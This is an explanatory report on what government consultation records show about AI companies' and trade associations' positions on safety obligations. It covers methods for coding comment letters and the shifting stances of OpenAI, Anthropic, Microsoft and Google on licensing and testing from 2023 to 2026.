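# What Public Comment Records Show About the Positions of AI Companies and Trade Associations on Safety Rules

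## What are the public comment records on AI, and who writes them?

Governments that plan rules on artificial intelligence (AI) usually ask the public for written comments first, and they publish most of them. Companies, trade associations, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens all contribute. Since 2020, the European Union, US federal agencies and US state legislatures have collected many thousands of these comments. The companies that build the most capable AI models comment regularly, and their comments are one of the main public sources of information about the legal duties they say they would accept and those they oppose.

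A comment letter is a written submission to a government body that has asked for views, or to a legislator about a bill. US federal agencies keep the letters from each consultation, along with the notice that invited them, in an official file called a docket. Anthropic's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is a typical letter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addressed it on 9 March 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI security. The company quoted the docket number, NIST-2025-0035, and sent the letter through regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies post comments. Anyone can look up that number and read the other submissions.

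### Four kinds of record

Three of the five large federal consultations described below began with a request for information (RFI), and the other two began with a request for comment (RFC). In both kinds of notice, an agency asks for views without proposing a rule, and it takes on almost no duty by asking. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), for example, warned in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it "will not respond to individual submissions" and that no response would commit it to pursue the ideas submitted. Some agencies do more than they must. At the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, an employee read every comment that arrived in 2023. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency,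 published an overview of the letters on AI agents, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

The law requires more of an agency once it proposes a rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must publish its proposal, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so a company's lawyers write partly for a future judge. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of the evidence in federal AI comments, that many of the federal proposals and requests on AI have produced no regulation.

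The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, consults in several ways. It may publish a questionnaire in which respondents answer some questions on a numerical scale and others in their own words. It may invite feedback on a plan or a draft through its "Have Your Say" portal, where anyone can write a few lines or attach a long paper. Or it may run a targeted consultation with chosen groups, such as the providers of general-purpose AI models. The Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to consult widely, but the Commission does not have to follow the answers.

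Open feedback tends to be short. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that 94.1% of the 4,325 responses to a 2025 consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, were brief texts typed into the web form. Companies and associations are more likely to attach a position paper, so most of what they say is in a small part of the record.

State legislatures in the United States have no close equivalent to a docket. A company that wants to change a bill writes to its sponsor or to the committee that will hear it, sends a witness to testify, or registers as a supporter or an opponent. In California, committee staff list the registered supporters and opponents in the analysis they publish before a hearing. Once a bill has passed, companies may write to the governor and ask for it to be signed or vetoed. Legislators and governors don't have to reply.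 Letters on bills are useful for learning a company's position because companies write them in response to particular clauses, whereas a company answering an RFI can keep to general principles.

### The main consultations and their size

The table lists six large consultations in order of date.

| Consultation | Open for comment | Subject | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, White Paper on AI | 19 February to 14 June 2020 | Options for a future EU law on AI | 1,216 |
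| NTIA, AI accountability | From 13 April 2023 | Audits, assessments, certification | Over 1,440 |
| NTIA, open-weight models | From February 2024 | Risks and benefits of releasing model weights | 332 |
| OSTP, AI Action Plan | 6 February to 15 March 2025 | Priorities for federal AI policy | 10,068 |
| OSTP, regulatory reform | 26 September to 27 October 2025 | Federal rules that hinder AI | Hundreds |
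| NIST, AI agents | January to March 2026 | Security of AI systems that act on a user's behalf | Over 80 substantive filings |

These totals are a poor guide to how much industry wrote. The EU figure of 1,216 contributions comes from *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023). AENEAS, an industry body for European electronics, reports a slightly higher figure of over 1,250 in *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), including position papers sent separately from the survey. Of the 1,216 contributions, 460 did not identify the sender. Tallberg and colleagues also excluded 132 from private citizens and 119 from bodies outside the EU. Of the remaining 505, 201 came from companies or business associations, only 52 of which worked in technology. The consultation closed more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so hardly anyone was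 writing about the general-purpose models that dominate the later American letters.

NTIA asked the public 34 questions in 2023. Its report on the responses, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), attributes about 1,250 of the comments to individuals and about 175 to institutions. Industry, including trade associations, sent about 48% of the institutional letters, advocacy groups 37% and research organisations 15%. Industry therefore sent about 84 letters, roughly 6% of all comments. The agency held a second consultation after President Biden ordered it to review AI models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to run, are widely available. That consultation received 332 comments, according to the total NTIA (2024) announced that April.

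The AI Action Plan request drew by far the most replies. The official count comes from NITRD, the federal programme for computing research, whose coordination office posted the letters. Articles from the first weeks, such as one by the law firm Mintz (2025), use a lower, early count of 8,755. The IAPP, the privacy profession's association, reviewed the responses and found that about 755 came from organisations, including nonprofits, state and local governments, professional bodies and academics as well as companies. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom were worried about copyright, so very little of the largest AI docket concerns safety rules.

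OSTP's second request, in autumn 2025, asked which federal statutes and rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The news outlet Axios, in *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025), reported hundreds of comments and described the exercise as a chance for industry to tell the government what not to regulate. OSTP wrote in its notice that the benefits of AI could not come from complete deregulation. But none of its six questions asked which new safeguards a company would accept, so a firm that favoured some had little occasion to say so. A letter that doesn't mention new safeguards is therefore weak evidence that its writer opposed them.

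The NIST consultation on AI agents was narrower and more technical. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reports over 80 filings, counting only substantive ones. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic took part, along with security companies and many of the associations described below.

### The companies and their associations

Most business letters on AI safety come from three kinds of firms or from organizations that represent them. Frontier developers, most clearly OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. Cloud providers rent out the computing power on which developers train and run models. Deployers use AI systems in their own business, such as a bank that screens loan applications or an employer that sorts job candidates. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard study of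 the Action Plan responses, covers letters from the deployers JPMorgan Chase, Johnson & Johnson and PepsiCo.

Some companies rent out computing power, develop AI models and use those models in their own products or operations. Microsoft rents out computing power through Azure, trains its own models and builds AI into the products its staff and customers use. Google runs Google Cloud, trains Gemini and uses its models in its search engine. Amazon has the largest cloud business, a family of models named Nova and a retail operation that relies on AI throughout. When one of these companies comments on who should bear a duty, the answer affects several of its own divisions, and readers cannot always tell which division most influenced the text.

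A trade association is a body funded by member companies that speaks for them to government. Six appear often in the AI records:

- BSA, also known as the Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses.
- The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is, in the description of the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, a global tech trade association. Its members make hardware as well as software.
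- TechNet is a network of technology executives. The letterhead of TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists offices in Sacramento, Austin, Tallahassee and other state capitals, which suits it to work on state bills.
- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents internet and communications companies, the large online platforms among them.
- The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every sort, most of them deployers at most. Richards (2025), who signed its letter on regulatory reform, presented the request as critically important to "the business community" as a whole.
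- The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models, and it files in its own name, as in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

Researchers classify trade associations differently. NTIA placed them under industry, while Tran and colleagues gave them their own category. In their analysis of all 10,068 responses, Carvão and colleagues sorted every trade association into "civil society", along with non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase. The civil society percentages in that analysis therefore include bank and business lobbies.

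### The duties in dispute

A safety obligation is a legal duty meant to reduce harm from AI. The mildest one discussed in the letters is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish information such as its safety policy or test results but lets it decide what to do about them. Pre-release testing requires the developer or someone else to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, before the developer makes it available. An independent audit is a check by an outside party, either of the model or of whether the developer followed its own safety rules. Incident reporting requires a company to tell an authority when something dangerous has happened, such as the theft of a copy of a model.

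Licensing is the strictest approach because a model or its developer needs government permission, which officials can refuse, before training or release. NTIA raised both audits and licensing in its 2023 request for comment, so that docket is useful for comparing responses to the two.

The Commission's 2020 list was rather different. Respondents rated the importance of mandatory requirements on training data quality, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety. These are duties for AI systems with a known use, and the list did not include testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities.

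Three more terms help in reading the letters. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot withdraw it after release, so duties that assume the developer keeps control suit it poorly. Preemption is federal law overriding state law. It imposes no safety duty, but it determines whether state duties apply, and Mintz identified it as one of the main concerns in the first Action Plan letters to become public. Conditional support means backing a rule only if the government makes specified changes or specified facts hold. A letter may welcome a proposal at the start and set such conditions a few pages later.

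### Who is missing, and which letters are hard to get

Private citizens write most of the comments, but most of theirs are short. Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of notices, for AI terms. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies, all of which had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, including 8,327 from individuals. Most of the others they dropped for length were form letters, typically of a little over a hundred words. After further cuts for duplicates and unreadable files, 2,664 documents remained. Companies wrote 709 of these, more than any other group, even without counting their trade associations.

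Filing is voluntary, so some companies don't comment. Tesla submitted nothing on the AI Action Plan, according to Carvão and colleagues. The docket doesn't show whether a firm that stays out has no view, prefers to leave the subject to an association, or expects a private meeting to be more effective. In Europe, Tallberg and colleagues could not say how representative their respondents were, because no one has a list of all the organisations with a stake in AI. Organisations based in Belgium were unusually numerous, as one would expect with lobbies keeping offices in Brussels. Earlier research on EU consultations is divided over whether business is over-represented in general, but some of it found that the over-representation grows when a subject is technical and attracts little public attention.

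Other gaps come from how agencies publish. Tran and colleagues had to file requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its documents, to obtain 146 comments that the agencies had not made public. The government did not release the Action Plan letters until 24 April 2025, almost six weeks after the deadline, and until then outsiders could read only those the writers had posted themselves. NITRD's office also worked to remove proprietary and copyrighted material before it put the letters online. NIST (2026) told commenters to leave such material out because it would post every letter "without change or redaction". A developer's unpublished test results or security arrangements are therefore unlikely to appear in these files, even where they would be the best evidence for its argument.

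Letters on state bills are the hardest to collect. No national website gathers them as regulations.gov does for federal comments, and legislatures differ in what they put online. A committee's analysis may list a company as opposed to a bill without including the company's reasons, and the letter explaining them is often public only because the company, a journalist or the bill's sponsor posted it.

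## How is a letter turned into a position that can be compared?

Two companies that answer the same request for information rarely write about the same things. One may write ten pages on testing and never mention audits, while another covers a dozen topics in a paragraph each. To compare their positions, a researcher has to reduce both letters to answers to the same questions, which social scientists call coding. The researcher chooses a list of obligations, finds the passages that concern each one, and records whether the writer supports it, supports it with conditions, opposes it or never mentions it. A second person or a language model codes the same letters as a check, and then the researcher compares the writers. The choices at each step can change the answer a good deal, and the people who have analysed the AI dockets made them in very different ways.

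### Choosing the obligations and finding the passages

Each item on the list has to be narrow enough that two readers would agree on whether a sentence is about it. "Safety testing" is too broad, because a company may praise its own tests while opposing a law that would require them. If the item is "a law requires developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release", praise for voluntary testing no longer counts as support.

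A real proposal is usually the best source of wording to compare letters against. InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, scores about 600 companies and 300 industry groups on their climate lobbying, partly from their consultation comments. According to its *LobbyMap Methodology*, analysts compare each statement with an outside benchmark, either the findings of the UN's climate science panel or the government's own policy. AI policy has no scientific benchmark of that standing, so anyone coding AI letters has to use the text of a bill or an agency's question, which is at least the text the company was responding to.

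A fixed list will also miss concerns in the letters that the researcher didn't expect. To address this in their work on the Digital Fairness Act, Bertaglia and colleagues gave a language model seven categories from the planned law and let it add a new label when none fit. The new labels accounted for 11.4% of the items it extracted and covered subjects such as age verification and the ownership of digital goods.

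The same researchers made the model attach an exact quotation to every item, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the source text exactly or nearly. Anyone who codes comment letters should do the same, because a reader who doubts a code can then look up the sentence behind it. Checking quotations catches invented passages but not missed ones. Their model also read long documents one paragraph at a time, which works better for identifying topics than positions. If a company welcomes audits on page two but on page nine makes its support depend on federal law overriding state law, a model that sees single paragraphs will record unconditional support.

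### Coding, and checking the codes

Support and opposition are fairly easy to code. Conditional support is harder, because the condition may be small, such as protection for trade secrets, or so large that the duty would probably never take effect. InfluenceMap's five-point scale puts "supporting with exceptions" in the same class as "not supporting", one step above outright opposition. That is reasonable for measuring whether companies fully back climate policy, but a study of comment letters should distinguish a company that would accept audits once a professional standard exists from one that rejects them altogether. It is safer to code conditional support separately and record the condition.

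InfluenceMap also puts "no position" and "mixed position" together in the middle of its scale. A study of letters needs to separate them here too, because a company with mixed views, unlike a silent one, has told the government something.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI risks insurers cover, offers a good procedure for the second coder. Three people independently coded every entry from the same evidence. They used language models to find sources and spot inconsistencies, but not to decide codes. When they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code, so a doubtful "covered" became "silent". Under the same rule, a letter whose "support" was doubtful would be coded as conditional support or silence.

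Coders usually report how often they agreed, and the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose that 90% of the entries in a study are silence, which is quite possible when the list is long and the letters are short. Two careless coders who each write "silence" nine times in ten, at random, will agree on 82% of entries (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

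κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two careless coders score 0. Tran and colleagues, who coded the sources that federal letters cite, had a kappa of 0.71 for where a citation appeared and 1.00 for what kind of item it was.

Language models now do much of this work, and they are better at some parts of it than others. Najera, Moon and colleagues (*When Models Disagree*, 2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models correctly identified whether the writer supported or opposed the rule in 91% to 96% of the 150 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand. When the models also had to pick the writer's main argument from a list of 17, accuracy fell to between 41% and 70%.

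All four models agreed on only 1.4% of the comments when they worded the main argument themselves, but on 29.9% when they chose from the list of 17. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid the disagreement without settling it. The models' success in identifying support and opposition is encouraging for the study of company letters, but each of the comments was for or against a single rule. In a letter that deals with six obligations, a model has to identify the company's position on each one, often with conditions attached.

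### A worked example

The two letters in this example and the companies that wrote them are invented. Both companies are responding to a consultation on six obligations: pre-release testing, independent audit, disclosure, incident reporting, licensing and liability for harm. In Letter A, the company supports the first four, opposes licensing and does not mention liability. In Letter B, the company supports testing, disclosure and licensing and does not mention the other three.

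| Obligation | Letter A | Letter B | Do they match if silence is dropped? | Do they match if silence counts as non-support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Support | Support | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Support | Silence | Left out | No |
| Disclosure | Support | Support | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Support | Silence | Left out | No |
| Licensing | Opposition | Support | No | No |
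| Liability | Silence | Silence | Left out | Yes |
| **Agreement** | | | **2 of 3 (67%)** | **3 of 6 (50%)** |

Both figures are correct. If the researcher drops silence, the result describes only the obligations that both companies discussed, here three of the six. If the researcher treats silence as non-support, the result covers all six obligations, but it counts the companies as agreeing about liability, which neither mentioned. A third option is the share of obligations that both companies support, which is 2 of 6, or 33%.

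Kappa is 0 under both rules in the table. Company A supports four of the six obligations and company B supports three, and two unrelated companies with those rates of support would match half the time by chance. There are too few entries to rely on the figure, but it suggests that 67% is weak evidence that the two companies think alike.

The coding of conditional support also changes the agreement rate. Suppose company B will accept mandatory testing only if federal law overrides state law. If the researcher groups conditional support with opposition, as InfluenceMap's scale nearly does, testing no longer counts as a match. Agreement is then 1 of 3 if silence is dropped and 2 of 6 if it counts as non-support, which is 33% either way.

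### What this means for claims that "industry agrees"

A headline writer could use the invented letters to report that companies agree on two thirds, half, or a third of safety rules. The writer could also accurately report that neither company opposed incident reporting, although only one mentioned it.

Imbue, an AI company that filed its own comment in NTIA's 2023 consultation on accountability, later analysed the whole docket. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* describes "risk-based" regulation, in which duties grow with the danger of the system or its use, as close to a consensus among corporations. By its count, 20 of the 52 corporations that commented used the words "risk-based", and all of those but Imbue itself were in favour. Support is 95% (19 of 20) if the other 32 corporations are left out, and 37% (19 of 52) if they are counted as non-supporters. The real share is higher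 than 37%, because Microsoft and others described the same approach in different words, but Imbue does not say how many did. A company can also support a risk-based approach and still oppose audits, licensing and every other duty on the list.

The government's own summary of that docket has a similar problem. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) reviews areas of "significant commenter agreement", by which the agency meant views held by a significant plurality, if not a majority. A plurality can be well under half, so most commenters may never have raised a point that the report lists as an area of agreement.

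It would help to know why a company stays silent. Hansford, Depaoli and Canelo faced the same question in *Estimating the Ideal Points of Organized Interests in Legal Policy Space*, which uses the briefs that outside groups file in US Supreme Court cases to place the 600 most active groups on a scale from liberal to conservative. Groups choose the cases in which they file, and Hansford and colleagues reasoned that a group will tend to stay out when it hardly cares which side wins. A statistical model that accounted for this placed the groups quite differently from one that treated missing briefs as random.

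Missing positions in comment letters are surely not random, and indifference explains only some of them. A company may leave out a subject because it strongly dislikes the rule but doesn't want to oppose it on record, or because the agency never asked, as with new safeguards in OSTP's request on regulatory reform. The EU's 2020 questionnaire avoided much of this problem because every respondent rated the same list of requirements. For ordinary letters, it is sensible to publish the number of silent companies next to the number in favour, so that readers can calculate support with and without the silent companies.

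### The Harvard study of the Action Plan letters

The most ambitious attempt to code an AI docket used a different method. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of the Action Plan letters closely and used a language model to label all 10,068. The 45 came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital bodies, six industry associations, three companies outside technology, and 11 academic bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks.

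For the full set, the model had to decide whether each submitter belonged to Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society. It then chose a primary and a secondary "worldview" from six that Carvão and other co-authors had set out in an earlier paper:

- Accelerationists want speed and deregulation.
- Responsible AI Advocates stress fairness, accountability and transparency.
- Open AI Innovators favour open-source models and shared data.
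- Safety Advocates put the prevention of catastrophic and long-term risks first.
- Public Interest AI covers rights, consent and who benefits.
- National Security Hawks treat AI as a strategic asset in competition between countries.

The researchers first tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on the same labelling. They agreed on the type of submitter about 99% of the time and on worldview about 85% of the time. The researchers chose Gemini for the full run because it was much cheaper, and added rules and counterexamples to its instructions for cases where the worldviews overlap. Gemini also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The researchers then corrected a few errors by hand, including a Microsoft engineer's personal comment that Gemini had attributed to Big Tech. The final counts were 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech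 and 9,318 from Civil Society.

Carvão and colleagues found that nearly all of industry wanted American leadership in AI and light regulation, but that companies differed on how to get there. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned towards the accelerationist view, which venture capital investors held most strongly. Older suppliers of business technology, such as IBM, Microsoft and Intel, gave more weight to trust and documentation, but wanted voluntary frameworks for them. There was little interest in safety rules in general, with Anthropic the notable exception. The industry associations favoured one national standard with voluntary measures, and their letters were closer to those of the established technology companies than to those of the investors. Civil society groups asked for legal redress, bias audits and public oversight, and tended to welcome state laws that industry wanted Congress to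 override. JPMorgan Chase, Johnson & Johnson and PepsiCo fell somewhere between the two camps.

The close reading is the stronger half of the study. The labels from the full run are much harder to use as evidence about safety rules.

The 99% agreement on commenter groups is less impressive than it looks, because about 97% of the comments kept for analysis ended up in one group, Civil Society, and the model's instructions listed the 16 Big Tech companies by name. Two models that put 97% of comments in one group at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 99% still gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.8, which is good. The 85% agreement on worldviews is harder to interpret because the paper does not explain what counted as a match. Two models that each picked two of the six labels at random would share at least one label 60% of the time but pick the same pair only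 7% of the time, so 85% could be excellent or fairly ordinary, depending on the rule. The paper also does not report how often the model's labels matched the researchers' own reading of the 45 letters, which would have been a more useful test.

The full run counted trade associations as civil society, although the close reading kept them separate. This probably had little effect on the civil society percentages, since well over nine tenths of that group must be private individuals. It distorted the industry totals more, because they leave out BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce, which write some of the most detailed business letters in the docket.

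A more basic difficulty is that readers cannot infer a company's position on a specific obligation from its worldview. The study uses IBM as an example of a Responsible AI Advocate, yet IBM preferred voluntary assessments to mandatory outside audits. The study classes Intel as a Safety Advocate largely because Intel recommended security features in hardware, which would impose no duty on a model developer. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft are all classed as National Security Hawks, but Anthropic earned the label with a letter that backed government-mandated checks and strict export controls, while the other two emphasised supplying cloud services to defence and intelligence agencies.

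The instructions made such results likely. They required the model to use the National Security Hawk label for any comment that emphasised American leadership in the context of international competition. Such comments could not be labelled Responsible AI, even if they mentioned risk governance, unless they clearly focused on fairness or ethics. The Action Plan request was itself about American leadership, so a company that followed its framing already met part of the criterion for the National Security Hawk label.

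Finally, the model had to choose from six worldviews and could not answer "none of these" or record opposition or silence. In 463 cases it failed to supply a valid second label. Most of these were short, angry comments about the use of copyrighted work, which none of the six worldviews describes very well. The experiment by Najera and colleagues suggests that in less obvious cases, a short list produces tidier labels and more agreement between models, even though the comments still differ.

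### Other readings of the same dockets

Two other groups analysed the Action Plan letters, and both excluded letters from individuals. The IAPP grouped organisations' comments by theme and compared them with the plan the White House published in July 2025. It found that some organisations shared the administration's emphasis on innovation and others wanted more federal guardrails. Many asked for a risk-based framework and some protection around high-risk uses, which the plan left out.

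That does not necessarily contradict the Harvard finding that industry wanted minimal intervention, because the IAPP's 755 organisations are not all companies. The IAPP published no coding scheme and no count for any position, so "many" could mean 80 organisations or 400, and it is unclear how many of those were companies.

*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, came closer to the method described here. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 separate recommendations from 721 organisations, and kept industry associations apart from advocacy groups. The results showed, as the Harvard labels could not, that frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid the subject of evidence about risks. Other organisations did address that subject, and the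 docket holds 605 recommendations on it, including required testing and incident reporting. However, the summary groups proposals to require companies to disclose security breaches with proposals to allow it, so counting the whole group as support for mandatory incident reporting would overstate that support.

Imbue analysed the NTIA docket and counted 52 corporations and 31 industry groups. Its total of 83 is close to the figure of about 84 implied by NTIA's percentages, so the sorting of commenters at least seems sound. Imbue found that companies and their associations generally preferred self-regulation, while nonprofits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. Twenty-seven corporations and 18 industry groups mentioned NIST, and every comment that mentioned NIST's risk management framework or a similar standard was favourable. The framework is voluntary, so this support is weak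 evidence of which legal duties the same companies would accept.

Imbue analyzed the individual comments much more carefully. According to its *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC*, the team asked GPT-4 the same 15 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,198 comments at least three times and kept the most common answer to each question. They compared the results with their own labels for 18 comments and with the answers of 406 paid participants, who together rated 929 comments.

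Several of the team's lessons also apply to company letters. Five-point scales gave unreliable answers, and summaries often hid important content. When told to reason before answering, the model tended to supply evidence that was not in the comment. Both the model and the human participants also erred towards "yes", reporting concerns that the writer had never raised. In a study of obligations, that error would assign a company a position on an obligation its letter never mentioned.

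The main result of Imbue's *The need for trust* was that three quarters of the individual commenters called for regulation of AI. Imbue warned that people who write to an agency are not typical of the public. Its list of simple questions is the closest these studies come to coding by obligation, but the team used the list only for individuals. Its findings about companies came from word counts and selected examples.

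## Which safety obligations do frontier developers accept in federal filings?

In June 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft both told the US Commerce Department that companies should need a licence for the most powerful AI models. Three years later, OpenAI proposed a federal testing centre with no power to stop a release. Google moved partly in the opposite direction, opposing a single AI regulator in 2023 but proposing a new industry-funded body for frontier models in 2026. Anthropic's position changed least. It wanted the law to require outside testing in both 2023 and 2026, and its 2026 proposal gave far more detail about how this would work.

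The companies wrote to NTIA in 2023 and to OSTP in 2025 in response to those agencies' questions. Their 2026 positions come from policy papers and essays that they published on their own initiative, mostly with Congress in mind. Companies choose the subjects of these papers and have room for detail, so some apparent changes in position after 2025 may only reflect the freer format.

### Licences and registration in the 2023 letters

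About a month before NTIA's consultation closed, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to create an agency to license advanced AI. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) also supported registration and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models. A developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt the best available security. The government could also license suppliers of computing power. OpenAI compared its proposal with licensing in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing.

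OpenAI's support was conditional. The proposal excluded GPT-4, then its newest model, and would impose new duties on future models only if their capabilities were dangerous enough to threaten public safety. OpenAI committed itself to less on the other obligations. It described its own testing and saw a role for voluntary commitments while new laws were on the way. It thought outsiders could reasonably expect the kind of information in its system cards, which it publishes to describe a new system's risks and safeguards. It raised unsettled questions about outside assessments, such as how to choose the assessors and what standard they should apply, but did not say whether the law should require such assessments, and it did not mention incident reporting.

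Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) proposes more duties than OpenAI's letter but does not recommend a licence. Anthropic wanted the law to require external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, before any advanced system is released. The requirement would start only once good outside testers existed, because most people with the skill worked inside the AI companies. Companies would also have to disclose their evaluation methods and results, although they could keep confidential material private.

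Anthropic described a procedure for dangerous models in which the government would fund research on evaluations, use the results to set a risk threshold, and then require tests of every model against it. A developer could deploy a model below the threshold after a check that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were too weak, the developer would notify regulators and halt deployment until the model had suitable safeguards. Anthropic did not say who would decide whether the safeguards were suitable. The procedure would amount to licensing for the riskiest models if a regulator decided, and to a duty to pause and report if the developer did.

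Anthropic also proposed a confidential government registry of large training runs. Before starting a run of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a developer would register it and report the run's size, expected completion date, safety plan, and procedures for monitoring and halting it. The number of operations, or individual calculations, is a rough measure of how powerful a model will be, and Anthropic called the threshold a stopgap until better tests of capability existed.

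In its letter, Anthropic argued that auditors cannot find a model's full abilities if they only use it as an ordinary customer would, because a little extra training on a task can bring out skills that the model does not otherwise show. It was building a tool to let its audit partner, the non-profit Alignment Research Center, do that training without handling the model's weights. Anthropic also wanted government and industry to design a framework for incident reports together. It opposed rules requiring fully interpretable models, which no developer could build at the time, and laws making developers liable for every harm.

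Microsoft was the other supporter of licensing. Its May 2023 blueprint called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). Microsoft thought existing law could handle most uses of AI but wanted a new agency for the general-purpose models on which those uses are built. It repeated the licensing proposal to NTIA and called for a registry of high-risk systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. That September its president, Smith (2023), asked the Senate to require "safety brakes" for capable models that run critical infrastructure. In a paper on its responsible AI practices, Microsoft went further and backed a licensing regime that governments would coordinate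 worldwide.

Google disagreed about the regulator. It wanted a central agency such as NIST to advise the authorities that already oversee particular industries, "rather than a 'Department of AI'" (quoted from Google's letter in Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*). NIST writes standards but cannot enforce them, so Google's plan would have left enforcement to agencies for medicine, finance and other sectors, none of which was responsible for general-purpose models. Google accepted that audits and certification could give assurance about AI systems, but stressed that they would be hard to carry out.

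Some critics suspected that licences would benefit the companies that asked for them. The Washington Examiner reported objections that a single agency would strengthen established companies and that licences could hold back open-source developers. The companies' letters can't show why they supported licensing. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, so their agreement on licensing counts for less than agreement between two independent rivals would.

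In July 2023, Amazon and Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the start-up Inflection in making voluntary commitments at the White House, including internal and external security testing before release and public reports on what their systems could do. By the end of that month, all six companies discussed here had therefore accepted some form of pre-release testing, though not all had accepted a law requiring it.

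### What the government did with the 2023 proposals

In its 2024 report, NTIA recommended that federal agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems, in some cases before release. It also proposed a national registry of high-risk AI deployments and a national database of AI incidents, but it did not adopt licensing. These nonbinding recommendations were closer to Anthropic's letter than to OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

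Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, tried to turn the idea of registration into a rule. In September 2024 it proposed that developers report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anthropic had suggested. Companies would have reported runs planned for the next six months, the measures protecting their model weights, and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, and on an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

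The proposal would have given officials information but no power over a release. Two leading developers had already spoken favorably of the idea. Anthropic had proposed a registry, and OpenAI had said that registering large training runs could be appropriate. The proposal failed after a change of president, and no court or agency ruled on its merits.

### Voluntary partnership in 2025

NTIA had asked how to hold AI companies accountable, but when OSTP asked for views on an AI Action Plan in February 2025, it was carrying out an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

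Anthropic nevertheless asked for more safety rules than the question called for. It urged the government to build its own ability to test models for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to require testing if the evidence showed that those risks were critical. This was a weaker demand than in 2023, when the company wanted advanced systems to undergo outside red teaming before release.

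OpenAI dropped its earlier request for licences and proposed a voluntary partnership between the government and developers, with relief from state AI laws for those that took part. Google warned against disclosure rules broad enough to reveal trade secrets or help attackers get past a model's safeguards. Carvão and colleagues found that Microsoft's letter leaned towards voluntary frameworks, while Meta's and Amazon's leaned towards deregulation.

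Google, Meta and Amazon emphasise light rules, which is consistent with what is known of their earlier views. OpenAI's letter is more informative because the company replaced its earlier proposal for licences with a different one. The change of administration is an obvious explanation, since a request for licences would have had no chance in March 2025. OpenAI may still believe in licensing, or may never have been firmly committed to it, and the letter alone is not enough to tell which.

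### The executive order, the restrictions and the FRONTIER Act

At the start of June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The White House finished the details in early August, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*.

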